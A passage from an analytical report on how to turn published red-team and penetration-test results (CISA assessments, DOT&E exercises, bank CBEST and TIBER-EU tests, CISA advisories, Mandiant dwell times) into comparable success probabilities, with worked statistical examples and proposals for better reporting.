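A real attacker would have succeeded in two tests, not four. If the analyst treats each contained attack as a censored result, only the third test is still running in week 5. Its success then takes the survival curve to zero, so the estimated chance of success is 100%. That is the estimate for a case where nobody ever intervenes. To estimate the chance that attackers succeed despite the defenders, the analyst has to count containment as a final outcome, which gives two in five.

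If attackers reach the objective at a constant rate λ and defenders contain them at a constant rate μ, the probability that attackers succeed before they are contained is λ/(λ + μ). If attackers need 8 weeks on average and defenders need 4, that probability is one in three. Cutting the average containment time to 2 weeks or doubling the average attack time to 16 weeks would lower it to one in five, so an organization can choose whichever is cheaper.

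The formula assumes that the two times are unrelated, but a hurried team is easier to detect, and a careful one takes longer and may never set off an alarm. *Intrusion process modeling for security quantification* divides the attack into timed phases and allows detection to interrupt any of them. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021) simulates an attack in the style of the hacking group APT3. Against one of the modelled defenders, the attacker succeeded without interference about 80% of the time. The paper suggests that how defenders spread their effort over the steps of an attack may matter more than making one step much harder. It had no data on how the delay between a log entry and its analysis varies between defenders. Red teams could supply that data by timing detection, as Adobe does.

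Averages can hide the fastest attackers. *Mean Time to Breach* (Vakulov, 2026) cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike for breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another. Criminal groups needed 48 minutes on average, and the fastest needed 51 seconds. A blue team that always contains an intruder within 30 minutes would stop the average group before it reached a second machine, but not the fastest, so a test report should give every detection and containment time, in minutes where necessary.

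## Published results of United States government test programmes

An organization with only a few test results of its own needs to know how often similar teams have broken into similar organizations. US government programmes are an obvious source because some test dozens of organizations or systems a year. They publish many percentages, but few give the chance that a campaign reaches its objective. Often the programmes omit the number of attempts, or the percentage measures something else.

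### CISA's risk and vulnerability assessments

CISA and the US Coast Guard carried out 143 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments in fiscal year 2023. CISA (2024) says it tests civilian federal agencies, infrastructure operators it considers high priority, and selected state, local, tribal and territorial bodies. The Coast Guard tests maritime organizations. The organizations tested are not a random sample, and the number of assessments varies between sectors.

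A change in the mix of sectors tested can change the overall break-in rate even if no organization's security changes. Suppose testers break into 80% of water utilities and 40% of federal agencies (invented figures), and the sample contains only these two groups. If water utilities go from 30% of the sample to 60%, the overall rate rises from 52% to 64%.

The assessors look for the easiest way in that won't disrupt operations. They record the techniques that worked and sort them by stage of attack, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights or copying data out. The best-known result is that 41% of successful attempts to get in used "valid accounts", meaning real credentials that were stolen, guessed or left at their default setting.

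The companion infographic, CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), gives the same figure as 41.28% but wrongly describes it as a success rate across 145 assessments. It is a share of successes, as stated in the analysis. The percentages for initial access add up to 100%, which success rates for different techniques would do only by coincidence. Some techniques are listed at 0.31%, but even one success in 145 assessments would be 0.69%. All the percentages for this stage fit a total of 327 successes, of which 135 used valid accounts and 86 used phishing links.

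A success rate would require the number of attempts, which CISA doesn't publish. The same 135 successes are compatible with very different rates (the attempts are invented):

| Attempts with valid accounts | Successes | Success rate | Share of all 327 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 135 | 90% | 41% |
| 450 | 135 | 30% | 41% |
| 1,350 | 135 | 10% | 41% |

The share of organizations that assessors entered with valid accounts is also unknown. It is 93% (135 of 145) if the assessors recorded the technique at most once per organization, and lower if they recorded several accounts at the same organization.

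Shares are also a poor guide to trends. If valid accounts again produced 135 successes the next year while successes with all other techniques doubled, the share for valid accounts would fall from 41% to 26%. Organizations would have become easier to enter by other routes, but a reader might conclude that they had improved their passwords.

The assessors' habits also affect the shares. A team that gets in with a default password has less reason to try a harder attack on the web server, so that attack has few chances to succeed. CISA also notes that the same account can often serve in several stages, which means one password can be counted more than once. Valid accounts made up 42% of successes in keeping access, 45% in gaining higher privileges and 14% in avoiding detection, but these figures are not separate pieces of evidence that passwords are weak.

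The percentages in CISA's infographic imply 327 successes in getting in, 290 in moving between machines and 123 in copying data out. These figures count successful techniques, and one team may use three techniques at one stage and one at the next, so the stages can't be compared directly. Assessors also avoid copying out large amounts of data, so the low count at the last stage doesn't show that the defences there were strong.

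The analysis gives two rates per organization, both from the Coast Guard. In 89% of assessments, Coast Guard testers cracked scrambled passwords to gain control of domain administrator accounts, which can control a whole Windows network. They found default passwords at 94.4% of organizations. CISA doesn't give the number of Coast Guard assessments, but the smallest number that can produce 94.4% is 18, with default passwords at 17 organizations. If there were 18 assessments, the 89% would be 16 of 18, with an exact 95% interval of 65% to 99%. A larger total would narrow the interval.

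The 89% is close to the kind of figure a port operator would need for a prior. Adding 16 successes and two failures to a uniform prior gives a mean success probability of 85%. But testers usually need access to the internal network to collect scrambled passwords, and part of each assessment takes place on site, so the 89% probably describes attackers who are already inside the network. It also covers only one technique, so the share of organizations where testers gained such control by any means could be higher.

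CISA doesn't publish programme-wide figures for how many organizations kept the assessors out, how long the others held out or how many noticed the attack. It also gives little basis for comparing years. According to the 2023 analysis, assessors had previously used valid accounts mainly to get in, but now also found chances to use them at later stages. This could reflect a change in the networks, the sample or the assessors' methods. CISA published the 2023 analysis in September 2024, and its assessments page still presented it as the latest in October 2025.

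### Red teams in military exercises

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), runs a cyber assessment programme that Congress ordered in 2003. The programme pays for red teams to attack the networks of the armed services and combatant commands during major exercises. Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function such as transport. The testers succeed if they disrupt the mission the command is practising, which is harder than getting into a network.

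Most of the assessments that DOT&E counts are not test attacks that measure effects on missions. DOT&E reported 45 assessments for fiscal year 2021, but its *Cyber Assessment Program* lists only 12 that measured such effects during exercises. The others included physical security checks, discussion exercises and studies of individual tools. For 2023, the events listed in DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* add up to 50, of which 15 measured mission effects. Even if all 15 outcomes were public, a confidence interval based on them would be wide.

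The US Defense Department's operational test office, DOT&E, writes a classified report on each command or service it assesses and publishes only a summary in words. In 2023 it found that perimeter defences were effective at most of them. Defences against attackers already inside were often lacking, and red teams that got in generally succeeded. At several commands, perimeter defences and detection had improved, and defenders stopped the red team before it reached its objectives in more events than before.

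A greater number of events doesn't necessarily mean a greater share. Defenders who stopped the red team in 4 of 12 exercises one year and 5 of 15 in another would have stopped it in one third of the exercises both times. DOT&E may well have seen a real improvement, but a reader can't check this without the totals.

The distinction between the perimeter and the inner network is more useful, even without numbers. As an invented example, suppose a perimeter stops 70% of attempts and a team that gets through reaches its objective 90% of the time. A team with one attempt succeeds 27% of the time. A team with five independent attempts gets in during 83% of its campaigns and reaches its objective in 75%. The perimeter protects well against the first team but not the second. DOT&E similarly concludes that a persistent attacker is highly likely to get through any perimeter given enough time.

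DOT&E also runs longer operations in which red teams quietly look for ways in and then hand their access to some exercise teams. One such operation in 2023 involved three red teams and lasted about six months, while an exercise lasts one or two weeks. When an exercise team uses this access, the time spent gaining it counts as preparation for the exercise.

DOT&E's descriptions of perimeters also vary from year to year and cannot be combined into a success rate. In one earlier summary, DOT&E reported that red teams were more often having difficulty getting in or keeping their access. In its 2022 summary, it said that its red teams and advanced attackers "readily evaded" perimeter defences. A year later, it called the perimeters of most assessed commands and services effective. The defences may have improved, or DOT&E may have tested different networks or used "effective" in a sense that allows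 for occasional intrusions.

The difficulty of the tests has changed as well. In 2021, a staff shortage made the long operations, in DOT&E's words, more "part-time" than persistent. By 2023 DOT&E had expanded them, which made the tests harder for defenders. But the Pentagon's red teams had lost many experienced members over several years, which made the tests easier. As early as 2019, DOT&E described a widening gap between its red teams and state attackers. If defenders stop more attacks under these conditions, the change in their ability could be larger or smaller than it appears.

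DOT&E also says that commands almost always do better when it reassesses them, and it attributes the improvement to its recommendations. This is the best evidence of improvement in the public summaries because it compares each command with its own earlier performance. The evidence would be stronger if DOT&E published the number of repeat assessments and the results of both rounds.

### Weapon systems

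DOT&E also evaluates weapons and other military systems before the armed forces put them into full use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed test reports on such systems in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). It found that nearly all major programmes that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had cyber vulnerabilities serious enough to endanger their missions. Programme officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

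Because nearly all systems had serious vulnerabilities, the finding does little to show which systems are better protected. It does show that an official's confidence is weak evidence of protection. A serious vulnerability is not a completed attack, so "nearly all" is not an estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed.

GAO's report also describes a test in which two people gained initial access to a system within an hour and full control within a day. In another, testers guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. GAO selected these examples, so they show that testers compromised some systems very quickly, but a survival curve would need the times from all the tests.

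One of the test reports showed that a programme had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, so the earlier result was still a fairly good guide to the system's protection. The figure comes from a single programme and can't be used as a repair rate for the Pentagon as a whole.

DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems survivable in fiscal year 2025, compared with 40 of 132 in the previous nine years, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Survivability covers several kinds of threat, including physical attack, but the shortfalls in 2025 were mainly cyber vulnerabilities.

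The rise from 30% to 50% could be due to chance. The exact 95% confidence interval for 2025 runs from 21% to 79%, and if the underlying rate had stayed the same, a result at least this good would occur about one time in seven. Two of the six systems not counted as successes were "partially survivable", and counting them would raise the 2025 rate to 67%.

Missing results add more uncertainty. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations, DOT&E lacked the data to assess at least one of three qualities: effectiveness, suitability or survivability. If survivability was among the missing qualities in all ten, the share of survivable systems could range from 6 of 22 (27%), if none of the ten was survivable, to 16 of 22 (73%), if all were. Systems that reach the field early with little testing may be more or less survivable than the rest, so leaving them out could bias the rate.

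The office publishes its ratings of the testing itself, which it found adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. The limitations it lists include networks and subsystems that cyber testers were not allowed to attack. If these include a system's weakest part, the system can look more survivable than it is.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff by about half. A smaller office might assess fewer systems or assess them less thoroughly, and either change would make later figures harder to compare with earlier ones.

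### Airport checkpoints

One of the few clear counts comes from physical security. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Success was simple to define as getting the item past the screeners.

Checkpoints failed to stop the testers in 96% of tests, with an exact 95% interval of 88% to 99%. This interval is narrower than those from a handful of red team exercises, and it supports the fairly precise conclusion that checkpoints stopped very few attackers with these testers' methods and knowledge.

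The attempts may not have been independent, since one team could have used the same trick several times at the same airport. Suppose the testers made seven attempts at each of ten airports, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts at the same airport (invented figures). The 70 attempts would provide as much information as about 44 independent ones, and the lower end of the interval would fall to about 85%. The conclusion would hardly change, because the observed rate is so high.

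Generalizing from the testers to real attackers is harder. Homeland Security testers can learn how checkpoints work and use that knowledge to decide how to hide test items. An attacker without that knowledge might fail more often.

ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80% in a later round of tests in 2017, but did not report the number of attempts. If the screeners caught two of ten attempts, chance would produce a drop in the failure rate at least this large from the earlier round about 11% of the time. If they caught 14 of 70, chance would be a poor explanation. The government classified the detailed results in both years, and the public learned of them through the press. People are more likely to leak alarming results than reassuring ones, just as companies are more likely to advertise tests that they passed.

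### What would make the figures comparable

A programme that wanted to publish usable rates would have to count every attempt, including those that failed or that the organizers stopped. Most of this information should already exist in the testers' logs. It would also have to report each stage separately, together with the number of teams that reached it and the number that needed help. An annual table might look like this (all figures are invented):

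| Stage | Organizations | Testers succeeded | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get in from outside | 140 | 84 | 60% | 51% to 68% |
| Reach the objective after getting in unaided | 84 | 63 | 75% | 64% to 84% |
| Reach the objective after a leg-up | 56 | 28 | 50% | 36% to 64% |
| Whole attack without help | 140 | 63 | 45% | 37% to 54% |

A programme that published only the total number of objectives reached would report 91 of 140, or 65%, although the testers completed 45% of the attacks without help. In this example, the organizations with stronger perimeters also had stronger inner defences, which a single rate for the inner network would hide.

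The sample would have to stay stable too. The programme could retest the same organizations every few years, or draw a random sample within each sector and publish the results by sector. Retesting the same organizations shows whether they have improved, but after several rounds they may no longer resemble untested organizations. A random sample avoids this problem, but if testing is voluntary, the programme can sample only from organizations willing to take part.

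Keeping the difficulty constant is the hardest requirement. Assessors who use whatever works best will try different techniques each year, and they should, because real attackers do too. One solution is to add a small standard test to each assessment. For example, every team could spend its first three days on the same list of techniques, with the same tools and starting access, and try each one even if an earlier one had already worked. The results would give true success rates for those techniques and could be compared over time. The rest of the assessment could remain opportunistic, with its results published separately.

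The standard test would become easier to resist as defenders learned its contents and attackers moved to other methods. The programme could introduce a new list of methods every few years and use both the old and new lists on the same organizations for one year. If testers succeeded at 40% of organizations with the old list and 55% with the new one, readers could see how much of the change in results between years came from switching lists.

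DOT&E could publish, without revealing which commands were weak, the number of exercises in which the red team got in, was given access or disrupted the mission. In a year with 15 exercises the intervals would still be wide, but counts from several years could be combined if the sample and the difficulty had stayed the same.

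## Results from bank supervisors' red-team programmes

Bank supervisors come closer than the US agencies to repeating a standard test. They require large financial firms to follow a written procedure, and under the European procedure every exercise ends with a summary report that must cover the same required topics. But the results they publish contain even fewer numbers than CISA's.

### Two similar programmes

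The UK's programme, CBEST, dates from 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The Bank runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. It covers banks, insurers, asset managers and financial market infrastructures, such as payment systems. The regulators call the method "threat-led penetration testing", but it is a red-team exercise as this report uses the term, and testers carry it out on live systems.

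As in TIBER-EU, tests begin with threat intelligence. Outside specialists identify attackers who could plausibly do severe harm to a firm's most important services, and the testers imitate them. In 2025 these attackers were mostly states, organized criminals and malicious insiders. The Bank of England's 2023 report explained that insider scenarios test controls inside the network rather than at the perimeter. A success in such a scenario is therefore evidence about the inner defences only, as is a success after a leg-up.

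TIBER-EU exercises also take place on live systems, with agreed objectives, an unsuspecting blue team, at least 12 weeks of attack and a joint replay afterwards. Under the ECB's rules, the 12 weeks cover all the scenarios together, which testers may run in parallel or one after another. Three scenarios run in sequence would get four weeks each on average. The 12 weeks also include any time in which testers and defenders work openly together, as a last resort after a detection. Testers who failed to reach an objective in a 12-week test may therefore have spent only a few weeks attacking it covertly.

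The rules on leg-ups, the help that the control team gives testers, are more useful to a statistician because deadlines reduce the bias that this help can introduce into measured times. The testers' plan lists the leg-ups they expect to need and a deadline for each. If they miss a milestone, the control team should provide the help without undue delay.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires certain financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, although the authorities can change the interval. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* explains the rules for the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. Testing is mandatory for those that regulators have designated as systemically important globally or within the EU, and the ECB can add or remove banks. These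 banks must hire outside testers and an outside intelligence provider.

TIBER-EU is guidance on how to comply with DORA and its technical standards, which are binding. A bank can't count a voluntary extra test towards the mandatory one. If a bank breaks the rules, for example by letting the blue team learn of the test, the ECB can withhold its attestation and order a repeat.

Mandatory testing removes one source of bias. When testing is voluntary, confident organizations may be more willing to take part, and a supervisor who sees only their results will overestimate how well the others are protected. Under DORA, a bank selected for testing has to take part whether or not it expects to do well. But the results come from large banks, so they are a poor basis for a prior about a small one.

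### Thirteen British assessments

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarizes 13 assessments. It groups the weaknesses that testers exploited into five areas: infrastructure and data security, control of identities and access, detection and response, network security, and staff awareness. It doesn't state how many firms had any of these weaknesses, how many objectives the testers reached or how often the defenders caught them. The reports for 2023 and 2024 don't give these figures either. They do allow a comparison of which weaknesses the regulators chose to list:

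| Weakness in the test findings | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or badly stored passwords | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Excessive access rights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insecure configuration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poorly separated networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaps in monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive details exposed online | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing multi-factor authentication | Yes | Yes | In the advice only |
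| Unpatched systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weak protection of stored data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Failure to contain testers after detecting them | No | Yes | No |
| Help desks that don't verify callers | No | No | Yes |

The first six rows show that basic faults persist among large financial firms, but not that firms fail to repair them, because each report covers the firms in that year's cycle. Every firm could have closed its gaps after its own test, and the next year's firms could still have had the same ones. A reader would need results from the same firms in two rounds to tell whether they had repaired their faults.

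The other rows are harder to interpret. Failure to contain testers disappears from the list in 2025, perhaps because defenders improved, because fewer of them detected the testers in the first place, or because the regulators wrote a shorter list. The 2023 report gave examples of good practice, such as defenders who removed the testers before they could affect important services. The Bank of England noted that its examples came from individual findings, so this may have happened at only one firm. The test findings for 2024 and 2025 include no such examples, so readers can't tell whether any firm stopped the testers in those years.

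The 2025 report adds one new count, 469 "successful tactics", or about 36 per assessment. The regulators used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods in which a tactic is a broad aim, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. The catalogue has only about 14 tactics, so the 469 must include repeated uses or individual techniques. The Bank of England doesn't give the number of failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate from its count, as with CISA's.

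The regulators also write that firms with weak passwords or poor control of credentials were "more likely" to have user identities compromised, which implies a comparison of counts. This is plausible, but 13 firms is a small sample for such a claim. For example, testers might have compromised identities at six of seven firms with weak controls and two of six with strong ones. Even if the controls made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in the same direction about 9% of the time. The 2023 report also claims that firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt the most sophisticated or persistent attackers. This claim is circular if the regulators judged maturity partly by how firms fared in the test.

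Firms also rate their own threat intelligence as part of CBEST. In 2023 and 2024, the day-to-day work of collecting and analysing intelligence was one of the two lowest-scoring areas. In 2025 most firms rated it their strongest area, and scores in every area exceeded the firms' targets. The Bank of England takes the high scores as a sign of well-established processes for detecting threats, yet its test findings for the same year include poorly tuned alarms and undetected data theft. The improvement could be real, or the 2025 firms may have differed from the earlier ones or rated themselves more generously.

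Reports that describe findings without counting them also make it hard to distinguish one year's results from another's. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* attributes several sentences from the 2024 report to the 2025 one, and few readers would notice because the sentences fit the later findings so well. The same article concludes that it is hard to say whether British or American banks are better protected, partly because UK regulators don't disclose individual banks' results and partly because US regulators have no equivalent test.

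### The case against a pass mark

The ECB says a TIBER-EU test is a learning experience and a snapshot, so it should show a bank its strengths and weaknesses rather than give it a pass or fail. The UK regulators also describe CBEST as a way for firms to find and fix weaknesses.

This position is reasonable because the bank makes many of the decisions that determine how hard its test will be. It proposes which functions to include, sets the objectives, hires the testers and decides how much inside information to give them. The authority's test manager has to approve the scope and the attack plan, but a bank could still arrange an easy test. The ECB has found that banks learn more when they give testers more relevant information, but a pass mark would give banks a reason to share as little as possible.

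The choice of testers could matter most. Suppose a test has three independent scenarios, and a bank passes if it repels the attack in all of them. If a strong team would reach its objective in 80% of scenarios and a weaker team in 40%, the bank has a 0.8% chance of passing against the strong team and a 22% chance against the weaker one. It could raise its chance 27-fold by hiring the weaker team, without improving its defences. The Bank of England urges firms to change testers between assessments and questions those that don't, but a pass mark would give firms a reason to keep any team that had failed to reach its objectives.

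Three scenarios are also too few to judge a bank fairly. Even if testers were equally skilled at every bank, a bank where they succeed in only 20% of scenarios would fail this test 49% of the time.

The tests are used for supervision as well as learning. The ECB wants them to be "an effective supervisory tool", and each bank's supervisors assess its results and use them in their continuing oversight. In the UK, firms agree their repair plans with supervisors. Banks therefore already have some reason to want a good result, and publishing a grade for each bank would give them more reason.

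Anonymous totals for a whole sector would hardly do so, because one bank's result would barely change them. Unlike the descriptions, they would let a bank set a prior for its own success probability and let the public see whether a second round of compulsory tests went better than the first. Grades finer than success or failure would also distinguish a bank where testers reached the payments server unnoticed in week 2 from one where they needed nine weeks and two leg-ups.

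### The records that supervisors already require

European exercises generate most of the necessary data. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) requires the bank's summary to record the objectives, leg-ups, detections, departures from the plan and how critical each finding was. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires the testers' own report to cover the methods that failed as well as those that worked, which supplies the denominator missing from the CBEST and CISA figures.

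The testers should also state how sophisticated an attacker needed to be to succeed. In the ECB's example, a test imitates an attack by a state, but a moderately skilled hacker with existing tools would have been enough. This is a judgement, but it helps to show which kinds of attacker a success probability applies to.

| What the reports record | Statistic it would support |
|---|---|
| Objectives captured and missed, with leg-ups | Share of objectives reached with and without help |
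| Dated log of the attack | Time to objective, with missed objectives as censored results |
| Detected actions for each step of the attack | Share of steps detected, and the delay before detection |
| Methods that worked and failed | Success rate of each method |
| Sophistication actually needed | Share of successes within reach of ordinary criminals |

These invented figures show how a supervisor might use the first and third rows. Forty banks face three scenarios each, 120 in all. Testers reach the objective in 90 of them, or 75%. They needed a leg-up in 42 of these, which leaves 48 unaided successes. In 12 of the 48, defenders had caught the testers and the control team let them restart. A real attacker would have succeeded in the remaining 36 scenarios, or 30% of the 120.

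The exact 95% interval for 36 of 120 scenarios is 22% to 39% if the scenarios are independent. If scenarios at the same bank have a correlation of 0.5, the 120 provide about as much information as 60 independent ones, and the interval widens to 19% to 43%, which is still precise enough to be useful. A single CBEST cycle would give a much less precise estimate. If testers had reached their main objective at 10 of the 13 firms, the interval would be 46% to 95%, so the UK regulators would need to pool several years of results.

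The records have gaps. The ECB's attestation gives the length of the attack phase in calendar days, which doesn't show how many testers were working. Objectives also differ in difficulty. Reading one customer's record may be much easier than changing a payment, for example. Because a bank can set several objectives for one system, counting them all equally would give too much weight to banks that set many easy ones. It would be better to count the hardest objective in each scenario and to publish separate rates for reading data, changing it and interrupting a service.

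Someone would also have to turn the written summaries into data. DNB's *TLPT/TIBER Test Summary Report* (2026), a template from the Dutch central bank, lists analysing sector trends as one of its purposes. It has fixed fields for the dates of each phase but free-text fields for objectives and leg-ups. Two analysts could read the same paragraph and disagree on whether testers reached an objective without help. A one-page form with fixed answers, completed by the test manager soon after the exercise, would avoid most of these disagreements.

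### What confidentiality prevents

The testers' report could serve as instructions for a real attack. The ECB therefore requires code names and strict control of copies, and lets the bank keep the full report and show it to the test manager only on the bank's premises. The authority may hold the summary but not the dated log. The test manager would then have to note the times during the visit. Contracts also forbid testers to disclose results without permission, so they can't supply the times on their own.

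These rules are a good reason to withhold attack paths and the names of banks, but a weaker reason to withhold totals. The ECB expects each national team to analyse the results of all its tests and share the main findings "in the appropriate form". The teams may also send anonymized findings to a centre at the ECB, which combines them to assess the whole sector's resilience. The authorities can therefore largely decide the form of publication.

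The main difficulty in publishing anonymous results is the small number of tests. If a country has only three banks on the list and tests one each year, anyone who knows which bank was tested that year can identify it from the annual result. Combining results from several countries or years would solve this but delay publication. Authorities could also leave out any category with fewer than perhaps ten tests, and wait to publish until banks had completed their repairs.

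Publishing totals might still encourage attackers if most attempts succeeded. But the UK regulators already disclose that testers got in by deceiving help desks and using passwords left on shared drives, and attackers can act on that more easily than on a success rate of 30%.

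## Individual exercises compared with real intrusions

CISA has published detailed accounts of some of its red team exercises, written with the organizations it attacked. These accounts show what happened in each exercise, which programme totals can't. Comparing them with investigations of real intrusions gives some idea of how far a success probability measured with testers applies to other attackers.

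### Three exercises by CISA

In 2022, CISA's red team spent three months attacking a large operator of critical infrastructure with sites across the United States, at the operator's request. CISA (2023) reports in advisory AA23-059A that the team found no easily exploitable service among more than three million internet addresses, so it turned to phishing. It gained access through two of the seven employees it targeted. The team later took control of user accounts on the Windows network and got into workstations connected to the two sensitive business servers that were its objectives, but it reached neither server. A prompt for a second login factor blocked its access to one, and the covert phase ended before it could carry out its plan to reach the other.

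As far as the team could tell, nobody noticed the covert phase. The team then staged 13 events designed to provoke a response, such as creating administrator accounts and running imitation ransomware. Three drew a reaction: defenders isolated a machine, antivirus software removed a file, and four employees reported the ransomware. CISA nevertheless writes in its summary that the operator did not detect the team even when the team tried to attract attention. Assuming the events were independent, the exact 95% interval for the response rate (3 of 13) is 5% to 54%.

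Advisory AA24-193A (CISA, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise under the SILENTSHIELD programme. The red team imitated state hackers against a large federal civilian agency for about five months without warning its defenders, then worked with them for three months. The team entered one part of the network through a known flaw in an unpatched web server and took full control of that part. It couldn't move from there into the agency's Windows network because it had no credentials for it. The team got into the Windows network separately through a phishing email, then took control of all of it, including the most sensitive servers, with the help of an old password file. From there it reached a machine at another federal organization.

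CISA's summary describes the red team as undetected throughout the covert phase, although security software caught several of the team's tools, including the one in the phishing email. Staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators also spent weeks investigating unusual traffic without the security team's knowledge, while the red team watched them and changed its setup to keep access.

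CISA does not mention giving the red team any help in this exercise. The red team made some things easier for the defenders. It left the system logs intact, and after reaching its goals it imitated less sophisticated attackers to attract attention. It also promptly told the control team about the unpatched server. The assessed agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly.

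CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024 as advisory AA24-326A, describes a roughly three-month test at another infrastructure operator, which kept its industrial equipment on a separate network. The red team sent phishing emails to 13 employees. One employee opened the malicious files, but security software that the team didn't know about blocked them. The team then found a backdoor on a web server, probably left over from a programme for outsiders to find and report flaws. About two weeks after getting in, the team controlled the Windows network. It also reached several sensitive business systems, but never found a way to the industrial equipment.

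The defenders at this industrial operator began hunting for the red team only after CISA officially reported the backdoor and the flaw behind it, which a criminal could also have used. They declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks they removed much of the red team's access, leaving it with a foothold on only four machines, but it still reached some of the sensitive systems. Eventually the red team and the control team agreed that the defenders would stop blocking the red team and only report what they saw. The control team had also given the red team a leg-up by telling it which address ranges contained sensitive systems.

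### What a percentage would hide

The success rate across the three exercises can be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success | Multi-site operator | Federal agency | Industrial operator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the Windows network | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Access to at least one sensitive system | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
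| Access to every main target | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| Access to a sensitive system with no alert or investigation during the exercise | No | No | No | 0 of 3 |

Readers of the full accounts can choose the definition that suits their question. A bank worried about fraud might care most about sensitive systems, and a power company might care most about industrial equipment.

The accounts also show why an attack failed. At the multi-site operator, the team failed to reach either server. A login check stopped it at one, which is direct evidence that a defence worked, although the team had not yet tried possible workarounds. The result for the other server is censored, because the team ran out of time while it still had a plan it considered viable.

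Detection rates can mislead in the same way. The federal agency's software detected the phishing tool, but nobody acted on the alert in time. The industrial operator's defenders did well once the testers had told them about the backdoor, but the exercise doesn't show whether they would have found an intruder without that help. The testers stayed undetected for several months on a group of old machines without security software.

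Three accounts can't establish a typical success rate, because CISA chooses which exercises to publish and writes about them to teach lessons. But CISA says that gaining access to the system that manages Windows accounts is "not unusual" for most of its red team exercises. It rarely finds defenders who can secure and monitor that system quickly and effectively.

### The gaps DOT&E found

In 2021, DOT&E compared the abilities of advanced attackers, as described by US intelligence agencies, with what the Pentagon's red teams could imitate. The most common gaps were too little time on the network, limited tools, weak tradecraft, unrealistic rules of engagement and no plan for a coherent campaign from start to finish. In its 2022 report, DOT&E called the gap large and listed the same shortcomings. Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that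 the Pentagon's testers still lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to test major weapons against emerging threats, including cyber attacks.

Intelligence agencies classify much of what they know about advanced attackers so highly that assessment teams can't fully imitate those attackers. A red team can therefore follow its threat intelligence exactly and still leave out a state's best methods.

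DOT&E addresses the lack of time with the long operations described earlier, which it calls persistent cyber operations. These can reveal weaknesses that a short exercise would miss. For example, if a team reaches its objective at a constant rate of once per 12 weeks of work, it would succeed in 15% of two-week exercises and 89% of six-month operations.

DOT&E supported such operations at six commands in 2021 and seven in 2023, and it wants every combatant command to be eligible each year. It has also planned the operations around missions that span several commands, which helps with the missing campaign plan. To improve tools and skills, it lends red teams specialists from laboratories, universities and industry. But extra time and specialists don't change the rules of engagement, and exercise organizers seldom allow realistic disruption because it could interfere with other training.

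More time or access does not guarantee that a red team will succeed. In 2022, the headquarters networks of at least two commands were so well protected that red teams made no progress even after receiving network access.

### How long real intruders stay

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone discovers the intrusion. The security company Mandiant calculates it from the breaches it investigates. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in the previous edition. Mandiant describes a growing divergence between criminals, who aim for immediate impact and try to prevent recovery, and sophisticated spies and insiders, who try to stay as long as possible. In a related post, Mandiant (2026) links the longer median to attackers who remain undetected, often by hiding in network-edge devices that lack standard monitoring.

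Endigest, which publishes machine-written summaries of technical articles, gives an average of 122 days for espionage and for incidents involving North Korean IT workers. This figure is second-hand, so it needs some caution, but it fits Mandiant's description of two groups.

The attack phase of a TIBER-EU exercise lasts at least 84 days. That is six times the overall median dwell time, so the test can last longer than most criminal intrusions. It can still end too soon to resemble espionage, since 84 days is only about two thirds of the 122-day figure for those intrusions. The 84 days also include the time testers spend getting in, while dwell time starts once the intruder is inside. A military exercise of one or two weeks is no longer than the median intrusion.

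Dwell time is a poor measure of how long attackers need, because it ends when someone discovers them, not when they reach their objective. A ransomware group reveals itself by demanding money, so its short stay may reflect quick success as much as good detection. Mandiant also can't count intrusions that nobody has discovered, so patient attackers may stay much longer than the dwell times it publishes.

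### Tools, staff and suppliers

CISA's testers used a mix of free, commercial and custom tools. At the federal agency they used more than seven kinds of remote-control software to make detection harder, which is more than an ordinary criminal might use, but they got in through a known flaw and a phishing email. A state attacker may also know of flaws that nobody else does, like those in the private collection that RAND studied. Any attacker can benefit from better information. At the industrial operator, software blocked the phishing files partly because the testers hadn't known to test their files against it.

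Staff numbers are hard to compare, partly because CISA doesn't give the size of its teams in these accounts. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) also describes growing specialization among criminal groups, in which one group breaks in and another takes over. Endigest reports that this handoff took more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. Defenders who remove every intruder within an hour would usually have acted before the handoff in 2022, but not in 2025. A single red team that carries out every stage itself may not test defenders against that speed.

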